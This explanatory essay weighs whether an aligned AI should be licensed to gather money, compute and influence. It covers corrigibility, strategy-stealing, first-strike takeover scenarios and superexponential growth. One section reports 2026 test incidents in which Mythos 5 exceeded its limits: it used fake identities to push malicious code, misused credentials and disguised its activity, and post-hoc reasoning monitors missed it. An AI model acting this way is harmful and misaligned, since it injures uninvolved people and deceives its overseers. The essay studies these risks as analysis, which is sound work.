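# Letting Aligned AI Accumulate Resources: The Risk of Concentrated Human Power

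## What it means to let an aligned AI accumulate resources

An aligned AI is, roughly, one that does what the people in charge of it intend. Much of the research on AI safety concerns how to build one. Whoever succeeds will also have to decide how much money, computing power and influence the AI should gather on their behalf. Large amounts of these resources could protect the AI's owners, and perhaps everyone else, from an AI that nobody controls, but could also give the owners more power than any company or government has had.

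Suppose a developer has trained an aligned AI that follows instructions reliably, reports its own mistakes and stops when an engineer tells it to. Copies of it write software, trade, negotiate contracts and design hardware better than the developer's staff can. The developer also believes that a less careful or less lucky laboratory may soon lose control of an AI with its own goals. The AI will carry out whichever of two plans management chooses. Management could keep selling the AI's services, with each copy using only the resources a customer's job requires. Or it could tell the AI to earn money as fast as possible, spend the earnings on data centres, and build defences against hostile AI for as long as the threat lasts.

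A *licence to accumulate* is permission or instruction from an AI's operators to gather resources and influence on their behalf, such as the order to earn, buy and build. *Restraint* is the opposite policy, where the AI takes only the resources its immediate task needs. An AI's *principal* is the person or body whose instructions it follows, here the developer's management. A *rogue AI* pursues its own goals, and no human principal controls it.

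### What "aligned" leaves open

People use "aligned" for several properties, and the developer's AI could have some of them without the others. The narrowest is trying to do what the principal wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this version its standard wording in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018): an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compares the AI to a human assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but still counts as aligned, because he was trying to do what the employer wanted. Christiano means the word to describe only motives, so an aligned AI can lack knowledge, misread an instruction or make a moral error.

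In this definition, H is whoever operates A. If H wants to corner the market in a drug, an aligned A tries to do that.

Another property is *corrigibility*. A corrigible AI lets its principal modify it or shut it down, and helps the principal stay in control. This is separate from understanding the principal well, since an AI might constantly misjudge its instructions and still stop as soon as someone objects. Corrigibility protects against what the principal sees as errors in the AI. This is a problem for everyone else if the principal is bad, because refusing a cruel order would count as an error, and the principal could train the AI to stop refusing.

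A further property is having good values, meaning that the AI itself gives weight to the people its actions affect, whatever its instructions. Only this property would give the AI a reason of its own to refuse a harmful principal. Developers have grounds to be wary of relying on it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rules for model behavior, describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." The models should instead follow a chain of command consisting of those rules and instructions from OpenAI, outside developers and users. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of the social good, it would end up adjudicating morality at a very broad level.

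That is not pure obedience, because the chain of command includes hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override. Most of them prohibit things like contributing to catastrophe, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. They would stop a customer from using the model for many harmful purposes. But OpenAI writes the rules and its own staff approve changes to them, so they constrain the company only to the extent that something else makes it follow them.

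An AI can have the first two properties whatever its principal intends. If the principal of the developer's AI changed from a hospital charity to a general planning a coup, and the AI's abilities and obedience stayed the same, it would still try to do what its principal wants and shut down on request. It would also pass every test it passed before. So evidence that an AI is aligned in these senses, however strong, is no evidence about what its principal will do with the resources the AI accumulates.

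A good assistant might improve its principal by pointing out a plan's consequences and asking whether the plan is really what the principal wants. That could matter a good deal for a principal who means well and is confused, but it would give one who clearly wants to dominate others a better plan for doing so.

### Two definitions of corrigibility

Whether accumulation goes beyond corrigibility or belongs to it depends on whose definition one takes. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, started from a worry about incentives. An agent that maximises some goal will normally resist a change to that goal, since by the lights of its present goal the change looks like a loss. They wanted an agent without that incentive, and listed four minimum conditions:

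- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

They then studied the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its overall utility function $U$ joins two others:

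$U = U_N$ if nobody presses the button, and $U = U_S$ if somebody does.

$U_N$ is the programmers' first, possibly flawed, attempt to write down their own goals, and $U_S$ rewards shutting down. Combining them into a single utility function $U$ is hard. If $U$ rewards shutting down too little compared with continuing, the agent has an incentive to keep the programmers from pressing the shutdown button, for instance by deceiving them. If $U$ rewards shutting down too much, the agent has an incentive to provoke them into pressing it. Soares and colleagues wanted $U$ to create neither incentive, to make the agent shut down when the button is pressed, and to ensure that any successor the agent builds also obeys shutdown commands. They knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

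Their remaining requirement, that the agent should otherwise maximise $U_N$, bears most directly on the developer's choice. Nothing restricts what goes into $U_N$, which could be "tidy the warehouse" or "acquire as much computing power as possible." On this account, an AI that is allowed to accumulate resources can be corrigible, provided the programmers can still stop it, but an AI that gathers nothing is no less corrigible. Nayebi (2026), restating the 2015 requirements, describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than a specification of all human values, but corrigibility is also neutral about the programmers' purposes.

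Christiano's idea of corrigibility is much wider. His 2017 essay, also titled *Corrigibility*, describes the AI he would like to build as one that helps him find and correct mistakes in it, keeps him informed about its behaviour, helps him make better decisions, and helps him "acquire resources and remain in effective control of them." He calls an AI with these properties corrigible in the broadest possible sense. Shutdown is then a special case. The AI turns off because its overseer wants it to, just as it gathers resources because its overseer would want to have them. On this view, an AI that left its user poor and outmatched while rivals grew would be failing at part of corrigibility.

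A later post, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), discusses the idea that people with aligned AI can copy any method a rogue AI could use to gain influence. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that an AI which respects its user's short-term preferences, mistakes included, would do badly against rivals without that handicap. Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something more like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" than an instruction to start a car company. Better still, he wrote, would be a request to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want."

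*Flexible influence* is money, computing power, technology or authority whose use the holder can decide later. A billion dollars is more flexible than a warehouse of vaccine, which is valuable but commits its owner to a purpose. Christiano added that users may want the AI to accumulate resources that will serve their long-term goals even when they can't tell which resources those are.

Dai objected that Christiano's "short-term preferences" seemed very narrow when he discussed safety (schedule this appointment, fix this bug) and much broader when he discussed keeping up with competitors. Christiano answered that the narrow examples described a component used in training, not the AI that people would finally deploy, and that he meant the preferences a user would hold on reflection. This clarifies the term but leaves the developer with a practical difficulty. Managers can check whether an AI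 booked the right meeting, but they cannot check each purchase in an investment programme they do not understand. Whether they "remain in control" of the programme then depends partly on the AI's own estimate of what they would count as control. Christiano expects a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people to get such judgements right on average. The 2015 conditions are stricter here, since they require the AI to tolerate the programmers' actual attempts to switch it off, whatever it predicts they would think on reflection.

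The two definitions differ, but both describe a relation between an AI and its principal. Neither covers the interests of others, such as customers, citizens or neighbouring states. Christiano asks for an AI that keeps the user in effective control of resources, without reference to the people the user might control with those resources.

### The terms of a licence

Letting an AI accumulate resources can mean anything from giving a shopkeeper a bookkeeping agent to allowing an AI to bid for half the world's data centres. The permission can vary in at least five ways: who grants it, which resources it covers, how much the AI may gather, how long it lasts, and who can revoke it.

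It matters who gives an AI permission to accumulate resources, because some principals are limited by others above them. In OpenAI's chain of command, a user who asks a model to help a small business grow gives it a kind of permission, but rules set higher up limit that permission. The developer in the example is at the top of its own chain, so nobody above it can narrow what it tells the AI to do unless a law or contract applies. A government that commanded its own AI would be in the same position and would also have an army.

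Money is the most flexible resource and leaves the most familiar trail. Computing power is different because the AI runs on it. With more of it, the AI can run more copies of itself, or faster ones, which increases its capacity to gather other resources. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A small developer with a licence to buy computing power would probably have to deal with one of these companies, while any of the three could grant the licence over machines it already owns. Authority (seats on boards, government contracts, the right to run a power grid) is harder to count, and a licence that caps only spending would not limit it.

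The amount and the duration could be simple numbers for some purposes, but they are harder to set when the developer's purpose is defence. "Enough to stop a rogue AI" depends on how large the rogue AI is, which nobody may know, and "until the threat has passed" depends on somebody declaring that it has. If the principal makes both judgements, the principal can change the limits at will.

Corrigibility helps with revocation, up to a point. A corrigible AI guarantees that its principal can halt the accumulation, but it gives that power to no one else, and the principal profits from continuing. Halting also doesn't return what has already been accumulated. If the developer shuts down the AI after five years, the developer still owns the data centres, patents and shares that the AI acquired.

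Restraint also has to be defined, because an AI must use some resources to do anything. OpenAI's guidance on side effects comes fairly close to a definition. It says models should limit irreversible actions, favour reversible approaches and keep their actions proportionate to the objective, while balancing these aims against completing the task quickly and well. But what counts as proportionate depends on the objective. Buying a data centre is disproportionate for an AI booking a flight but quite modest for one told to out-build every possible rival. A restraint policy therefore has to limit which objectives a principal may set, as well as how the AI pursues them.

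### The dilemma

The developer stands to gain power from the licence, and others stand to lose it. Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others." Here, *power concentration* means a small group gaining lasting control over most other people, without effective checks. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the extreme form: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, that actor or group must use it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that others can no longer meaningfully contest or reverse it.

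A developer that lets its aligned AI accumulate resources could grow enormously rich, defend everyone against a rogue AI and oppress nobody. It would by then have the means to disempower people, but whether it did so would depend on its own choices and on whatever outside checks still had force.

The extreme result of accumulating resources is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, and may require a position that no existing or future attack could overturn. Defences good enough to hold against every rogue AI, including ones that nobody has built yet,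 would meet much of that requirement, so rival companies and governments would have little way to tell whether a developer wanted only to defend or to dominate.

The developer faces a serious danger whichever option it chooses. If it restrains its AI while a rogue AI elsewhere accumulates resources, the obedient system may be too small to stop the rogue one by the time anyone recognises the threat, and people could lose control of the future. If it lets its AI accumulate resources and the AI succeeds, a handful of managers, or whoever takes command from them, may hold power that no court, electorate or army can check, with an obedient AI helping them keep it. Engineering the AI to obey more reliably makes it less likely that this permission will produce another rogue AI, but doesn't make the people in command more trustworthy.

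## Why an AI that holds back could lose to a rogue one

The case for a licence to accumulate is an argument about competition. It has three premises:

- Somebody will build a dangerous AI, whatever the careful developers do.
- An AI that takes every resource within reach grows faster than one that takes only what its current task needs.
- An aligned AI that has fallen far behind cannot protect people from a rogue AI that has pulled ahead.

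If all three hold, an aligned AI has to grow too, and its principal has to let it.

A careful developer cannot stop another laboratory from losing control of a model, and one such loss may be enough to create the threat. A rogue AI could plausibly outgrow one that holds back, just as a firm that reinvests its profits usually outgrows one that pays them out. The gap may widen if computing power helps an AI acquire more computing power. The claim that an aligned AI must have comparable resources to protect people from a rogue one needs more support than it usually gets. It would be false if defence took far fewer resources than attack, or if governments could find a rogue AI early and switch off the machines it runs on. Christiano concedes at the end of his essay on strategy-stealing that people who hold most of the world's resources don't have to outgrow a rogue AI, because they can stop it.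 Restraint could then be safe, provided somebody was watching for rogue AIs and had the means to intervene.

### The strategy-stealing argument

Most of the essay deals with the harder case, where people can only compete. Suppose a rogue AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people, helped by aligned AIs, control the other 99%. Christiano argues that people can expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future if they divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the rogue AI, and each group gathers influence as effectively as the rogue AI does. There is then no important difference between the rogue AI and any one of the groups, so each of the hundred contestants should expect the same final share, and the 99 groups together should expect 99%.

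This depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that for any strategy a rogue AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that in certain symmetric two-player games the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy.

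An aligned AI's influence has to be flexible because people are still working out what they want, whereas a rogue AI whose goal is a universe full of paperclips can pursue it directly. Christiano thinks the two plans will look much alike for a long time, since most ways to gain influence use resources that anyone can use. If the rogue AI grows rich by trading, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and put the profits in a different bank account. Other strategies depend on favouring allies. A majority can copy a minority that does this, but not the reverse, because the minority has fewer allies to favour.

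But people keep their 99% only if their AIs pursue resources as energetically as the rogue AI does. A group that restrains its AI can no longer expect to keep its share. The argument therefore supports licensing aligned AIs to accumulate resources, but it supports 99 licences, which could go to 99 different principals.

### Taylor's symmetry result

The arithmetic comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which proves it for an abstract game. In a unit-sum game, $n$ players divide one unit of something, such as control of the future. Each player $i$ chooses an action $A_i$, and the outcome may also depend on a fact about the world, $X$, that nobody knows. Player $i$ then receives a share

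$s_i(X, A_1, \ldots, A_n) \geq 0$, where $\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = 1$.

The game is symmetric if its rules do not depend on who the players are, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who act together, and its policy is the probability distribution from which it draws its members' actions.

Taylor's main theorem applies to any coalition with at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, where $k$ is a whole number above 1. Given the other players' policies, the coalition has a policy that secures an expected share of at least $(k-1)/k$, whatever $X$ turns out to be.

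To prove this, Taylor divides the majority into $k-1$ teams, each the size of the minority, and lets any leftover players act however they like. Each team independently samples its actions from the minority's policy. Since the rules are the same for every player, each team has the same expected share as the minority, $m$. These $k$ equal shares cannot add up to more than 1, so $m \leq 1/k$. The majority receives the rest, which is at least $1 - 1/k$. When $k = 100$, this gives Christiano's figure of 99%.

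The majority does not need to know $X$. If the minority has correctly guessed which resources will matter, the majority can benefit from that guess by copying the minority's policy. The teams also do not need to coordinate with one another, and each needs only as much internal coordination as the minority has. This helps because, as Taylor points out, a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

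But a majority cannot always count on its proportional share. A commenter on the post showed that in some games, coalitions of nearly two thirds of the players can get no more than half. In a five-player example, everyone picks red or blue, and each player in the larger group pays one dollar, which the smaller group splits. Two allies pick different colours. If the other three all pick blue, they lose three dollars between them. If two pick blue and one picks red, they lose two dollars and win back $1.50, and this net loss of 50 cents is the best they can do. When the payoffs are rescaled to add up to 1, the three players get exactly half, although they are 60% of the players. Half is also all that the theorem guarantees them, with $k = 2$.

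Minorities have no comparable guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which each player names a number from 1 to $k$ and those who named the most popular number share the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a random number, which each outsider has a $1/k$ chance of guessing, so when $k$ is large the majority takes almost everything. If aligned AIs' restraint let rogue AIs gain more than half of the world's resources, people could no longer rely on symmetry for any share. If a company's obedient AI gained more than half, everyone outside the company would be in the same position.

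The theorem describes a game very unlike a real contest. All its players move once, simultaneously, so an "action" has to stand for an entire strategy. Real strategies also depend on a player's starting position, since a plan that suits the owner of a chip factory is little use to a farmer. Taylor therefore treats an action as a method for turning a player's own situation into a plan for gathering resources, but admits that it isn't obvious how to infer that method from an opponent's policy. In reply to a similar worry, Christiano says the aligned AI doesn't need to watch its rival. It can use whatever procedure the rival used to find its strategy, but on behalf of its own principal. This works only if the aligned AI is as good at finding strategies as the rogue one.

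The 99-to-1 starting point is an assumption as well. Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and avoided fighting one another would probably keep their share. He was less sure how the world would reach that point, because he usually worried about scenarios where alignment fails and unaligned AIs end up with most of the resources. He could imagine reaching it if developers had mostly solved alignment and a few rogue AIs still appeared by accident or through malice. The developer deciding on a licence believes it is in roughly that situation.

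### Where copying fails

Christiano considers the strategy-stealing assumption a good enough approximation to act on, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure of alignment. If people can build powerful AIs but cannot make them obey, building one would advance the AI's goals without helping people pursue their own. A milder version of the problem would remain if safe AIs were merely slower, for instance because they wait for human approval.

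Several of the other failures arise because people are easier to hurt than software. A rogue AI could threaten to release an engineered plague, but an aligned AI could not make the same threat because a plague would not harm its rival. Christiano adds that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which may be the greater weakness. An attacker could also leave the principal alive and change what the principal wants. An AI that serves "whatever Paul wants" would then serve Paul's altered wants. People could protect themselves by cutting off contact with one another, but many would refuse to live like that. Simple ideologies may also be easier to spread than complicated values, which would give their supporters a method that others cannot copy.

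Extortion could also give rogue agents an advantage. If agents with 1% of the world's resources can credibly threaten to destroy it unless they receive half, those with the other 99% cannot credibly make the same threat, because they want the world to survive. Christiano has no firm view of how serious this is. He worries less that agents willing to risk extinction will gain an advantage by using dangerous technologies that cautious agents avoid, because killing everyone deliberately seems to him much easier than doing it by accident.

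Rogue AIs might also cooperate better than human groups. If their goals are explicit enough to write down, several could merge into a coalition that pursues a compromise between those goals, while the human groups argue about how to govern a joint venture. Christiano expects human institutions to handle this reasonably well.

People also want things other than influence over the distant future. Suppose the rogue AI invests all of its 1% in that future and people invest a tenth of their 99%. The rogue AI then makes about 9% of the total investment, about nine times its original share. A majority could recover some of the difference by taxing those who save. The remaining items on the list are changes in values from one generation to the next, institutions with their own agendas, and strange possibilities involving simulated civilisations.

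A licence to accumulate would help with only some of these problems. It would directly address underinvestment, since an AI with standing orders to accumulate would reinvest its gains instead of spending them on consumption. The extra money could also pay for vaccines and bunkers. But the licence would not make a doomsday threat any easier to copy. And if the 99 groups are losing because they coordinate badly, the obvious remedy is to merge them, which would leave only a few principals, or one. Christiano's list can therefore support preventing rogue AI as easily as competing with it, and at least one reviewer of the essay came away thinking the assumption was mostly false.

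### Whether an obedient AI can compete

Wei Dai's objection about AIs that respect their users' mistakes applies to strategy-stealing because failing to understand a subtle plan is a common mistake. Dai concluded that nobody should assume strategy-stealing will succeed by default until someone describes how an AI could be both obedient and competitive over the long run. Christiano answered that "acquire flexible influence" is itself a short-term wish. This answer leaves the long-term planning to the AI.

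Dai pressed Christiano on what the AI would do. Christiano said that it would look for the kind of resources its user considers valuable, without causing downsides the user would consider serious. Even if the AI understood nothing about its user, it should at worst look for a strategy that is useful for many different long-term goals. If the user expects the resources rivals are gathering to be more useful than the AI's, the AI would serve the user better by gathering the same resources as the rivals.

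Dai replied with an example from chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program may see that it is getting into better positions but be unable to find moves that would do the same. The only remedy is to hand every decision to another program that plays directly to win, and to give up any preferences about how to play.

The chess example shows that following Christiano's instruction competitively means letting the AI make moves its principal could not have chosen. The instruction is still coherent, since a person can ask for flexible influence just as they can ask a program to win. Letting the AI make such moves is harmless in chess because the rules define winning and the game ends, but an order to accumulate influence has no such end.

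The principal can still order a halt. Dai pointed out that this safeguard is weaker if the AI follows what its user would want on reflection, since it might conclude that the user would want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that people may want to enforce obedience to correction in every case, for robustness, even where they would not choose it on reflection. Requiring this obedience makes the AI safer for the principal but slightly less competitive, because a rogue AI never has to stop.

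Dai also considered two options in case strategy-stealing cannot be made to work. One was to coordinate the world's governments, and the other was to gain an advantage big enough to take over the world and prevent rogue AIs from arising.

### When obedient AIs spread

Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, has described a future in which alignment succeeds but competition still turns deadly. He expects the first human-level AIs to follow orders, because obedience seems to him easier to achieve than good values, it lets developers correct mistakes, and people who run AI projects tend to like being in charge. He also doubts that the first such AI will prevent others from being built, an intervention that alignment researchers call a pivotal act. If progress is fairly gradual, the AI would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor everyone indefinitely. That could fail or start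 a nuclear war, and the AI's owners may not have the nerve to try.

Obedient AIs capable of improving themselves spread to more and more owners. Each new owner is another person who might attack first, and eventually one tells an AI to hide, build automated factories, improve itself and take over. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but whoever attacks first probably wins, and the others have no later round in which to retaliate.

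The AI that strikes in this scenario obeys a human principal, so it is not rogue. An aligned AI that holds back can therefore lose as easily to someone else's AI that is licensed to accumulate resources as to an AI nobody controls. Giving every principal such a licence would not solve the problem, because it would equip more people to strike first.

A commenter found a tension in claiming both that the first attacker wins and that a pivotal act isn't feasible, since a successful first attack is a pivotal act. One answer is that a pivotal act could be possible but so hard that decent people put it off until the worst of the owners goes ahead. Others doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside a few fields such as biotechnology, and pointed out that superhuman advisers would warn owners of disaster. Herd takes some comfort from the nuclear standoff, though it has involved only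 nine states. He thinks the world could survive for a while with a handful of very powerful AIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely.

Herd's preferred solution is to give obedient AIs broad powers to prevent a takeover. The governments that control the first of these AIs would declare a moratorium on building more and share the benefits widely to win other countries' consent. Their AIs would then enforce the ban with as little force as possible, perhaps by having a loose coalition of AIs and their directors monitor the whole world. Herd hopes that encryption could preserve some privacy under this monitoring, but he is unsure whether it can. Finally, the governments would use their AIs to work out how to build an AI with good values and hand control to it, before somebody ruthless gained control of the obedient ones.

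This would give the AI much more power than permission to earn money and buy data centres. An AI that must find every hidden laboratory needs access to communications, supply chains and private premises, and the authority to act on what it finds. Such a system might well work against both a rogue AI and a first strike. But it would also leave a few officials with the most complete surveillance system in history, and the plan ends well only if they give it up.

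### What the incidents of 2026 show

All of this assumes that dangerous AI is coming. The most relevant evidence so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a security exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, leaving internet access on and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The code was never approved, and AISI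 found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it did so because it kept looking for ways to finish a hard task. Errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was part of the simulation. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned to the moment before it and edited the summary from which the model resumed its work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. After about four of them, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm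 and was outside the exercise. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. These tests ran in a simulation, so no one was at risk. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic rated the worst of them about as serious as an earlier case. The earlier case, which Anthropic describes in a separate assessment of four incidents in its own testing, came closer to gathering resources. To get a phone number for registering an email address, Mythos 5 tried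 to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay with. This failed, but the model found another way to publish a malicious software package. It then used credentials leaked from a machine that installed the package to enter a real company's database.

The kind of rogue AI that justifies a licence would go well beyond this. It would have its own goals, keep what it took and use that to take more. Mythos 5 sought the phone number for its exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in those four incidents, and no coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The UK incident was worse in some respects. When someone challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate,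 with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. This is a small example of resources outlasting the run that acquired them. Still, UK AISI reports that the agents pursued their assigned task and that none tried to break out of the test environment.

Models from more than one developer show this behaviour. In a simulated version of the test, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's newer model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors. By contrast, when Anthropic replicated one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggests better training may be the reason, while AISI cannot rule out that newer models behave cautiously because they recognise a test, according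 to XenoSpectrum.

These incidents make it more believable that some developer will lose control of a capable AI, since well-resourced companies did not foresee what their own models would do. They provide little evidence about whether an AI that grabs resources outgrows one that doesn't. The most serious attempts in the UK incident failed, and a careful human reviewer was enough to stop one of them.

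The Mythos 5 incident also bears on the AI that would receive the licence. Mythos 5 was a commercial developer's model pursuing an assigned goal, and it overstepped its limits on a long, difficult task with open internet access and weak monitoring. Acquiring as much flexible influence as possible before a rival does is a longer and harder task, and it could hardly be done without access to the outside world. Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident, because they too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A developer that grants a licence because of the threat from rogue AI would need at least that kind of monitoring on its own AI.

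## How a small lead can grow into dominance

A developer that allows its AI to accumulate resources may be only a few months ahead of its nearest rival. How much those months matter depends on how fast AI is improving and what the developer does with its head start.

### What a lead in time is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path and one stays six months behind the other. If AI capability doubles every year, six months is half a doubling, so the leader's AI is always $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, six months is six doublings, so the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. In general, a lead of $L$ months makes the leader's AI $2^{L/D}$ times as capable, where $D$ is the doubling time in months. The same six-month lead therefore gives a larger capability advantage when growth is faster.

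"Capability" here can be anything that doubles, such as computing power, the number of AI workers or economic output. The advantage a given factor brings depends on which quantity it applies to. A company with 64 times as many AI programmers could finish a large project much sooner, but it would not necessarily win 64 times as many customers.

A fixed lead in time is most valuable during an *intelligence explosion*, which is rapid AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI, and $D$ shrinks. The leader enters each faster phase first, so its lead in capability grows even if its lead in months stays the same.

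### A model of growth that speeds itself up

A simple equation describes this kind of growth:

$\dfrac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1+\phi}$

In this model, something of size $Y$ has a proportional growth rate of $aY^{\phi}$, where $a$ is a positive constant and $\phi$ sets how strongly size affects the rate. If $\phi = 0$, the rate is always $a$. Growth is then exponential, and an economy that starts out twice as large as another stays twice as large. If $\phi$ is above zero, the rate rises with size, so the larger economy grows faster than the smaller one. This is called *superexponential growth*.

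When $\phi = 1$, an economy that starts at size $Y_0$ follows

$Y(t) = \dfrac{Y_0}{1 - aY_0t}$

If $a = 0.1$ and a leader starts at size 2 and a follower at size 1, the leader initially grows at 20% per unit of time and the follower at 10%.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

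The follower is always five units of time behind, since it reaches the leader's starting size of 2 at $t = 5$. Most of the change in the ratio comes at the end, so at $t = 2$ the lead has barely changed.

At $t = 5$ the leader's size becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (2.5 units, then 1.25, then 0.625), so infinitely many doublings fit into five units of time. No real economy could grow this way, because factories take time to build, machines need energy and materials, and waste heat must be removed. One of these constraints would slow growth well before the leader's size became infinite.

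The limit also affects how long dominance lasts. Suppose neither economy can grow beyond size 100. The leader reaches that size at $t = 4.9$ and stops growing, while the follower reaches it at $t = 9.9$. By then the ratio has fallen from 51 to 1. In this model the follower catches up after the original lag of five time units, however large the ratio became in between. To stay dominant, the leader would have to use that period to do something the follower could not later undo.

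### Why AI might bring growth of this kind

In the richest economies, output per person has grown roughly exponentially for 150 years, at about 2% a year. But Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, looked at a much longer record, in which growth sped up. World output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. A simple curve fitted to the whole series reaches infinity by 2047.

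Tom Davidson, who researches the economics of AI, explains both patterns with a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restart the loop if it can replace human workers in both production and research. More output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

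In the equation, the loop pushes $\phi$ above zero. If an economy doubles its machines and AI workers, it roughly doubles its output even with the same technology. But some of the additional workers do research that improves the technology, so output more than doubles. Ideas also get harder to find, and if each improvement takes enough additional research, $\phi$ falls to zero or lower. A few tasks that nobody can automate could also slow growth in the rest of the economy.

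In the most thorough survey Davidson found, all the economists thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But they had seen figures only for the twentieth century, and nobody had asked them about advanced AI. Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year was plausible this century but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

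### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a later analysis by Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, examines whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing its economy, without attacking anyone. Davidson considers only the economics, not the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, and says he holds his conclusions lightly.

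The main argument uses the growth equation with $\phi = 1$. If every country follows the same superexponential path, the share of the one that starts out largest grows until it produces more than 99% of world output. Growth would have to become very fast by today's standards, with output doubling every couple of years. An economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the larger economy 128 times the size of its rival.

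Countries that trade freely share the inputs to growth, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc, not the individual country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

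Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly come to dominate the world economy. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the industrial revolution. The United States now produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. If its output grew eightfold relative to the rest, the ratio would be 8 to 3, giving it a little over 70% of world output. The comparison is loose, since Britain started from a tiny share and took centuries. The United States and its allies already produce just over half of world output, so as a bloc they would not need such a large increase.

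However, no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on steps carried out in many countries, and a country acting alone would have to reinvent technology such as the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. It would need about 1.6 doublings to recover, which takes 19 months if output doubles yearly and 11 days if it doubles weekly. The leader might avoid this loss altogether, because a credible threat to stop trading would help it negotiate terms that preserved its lead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

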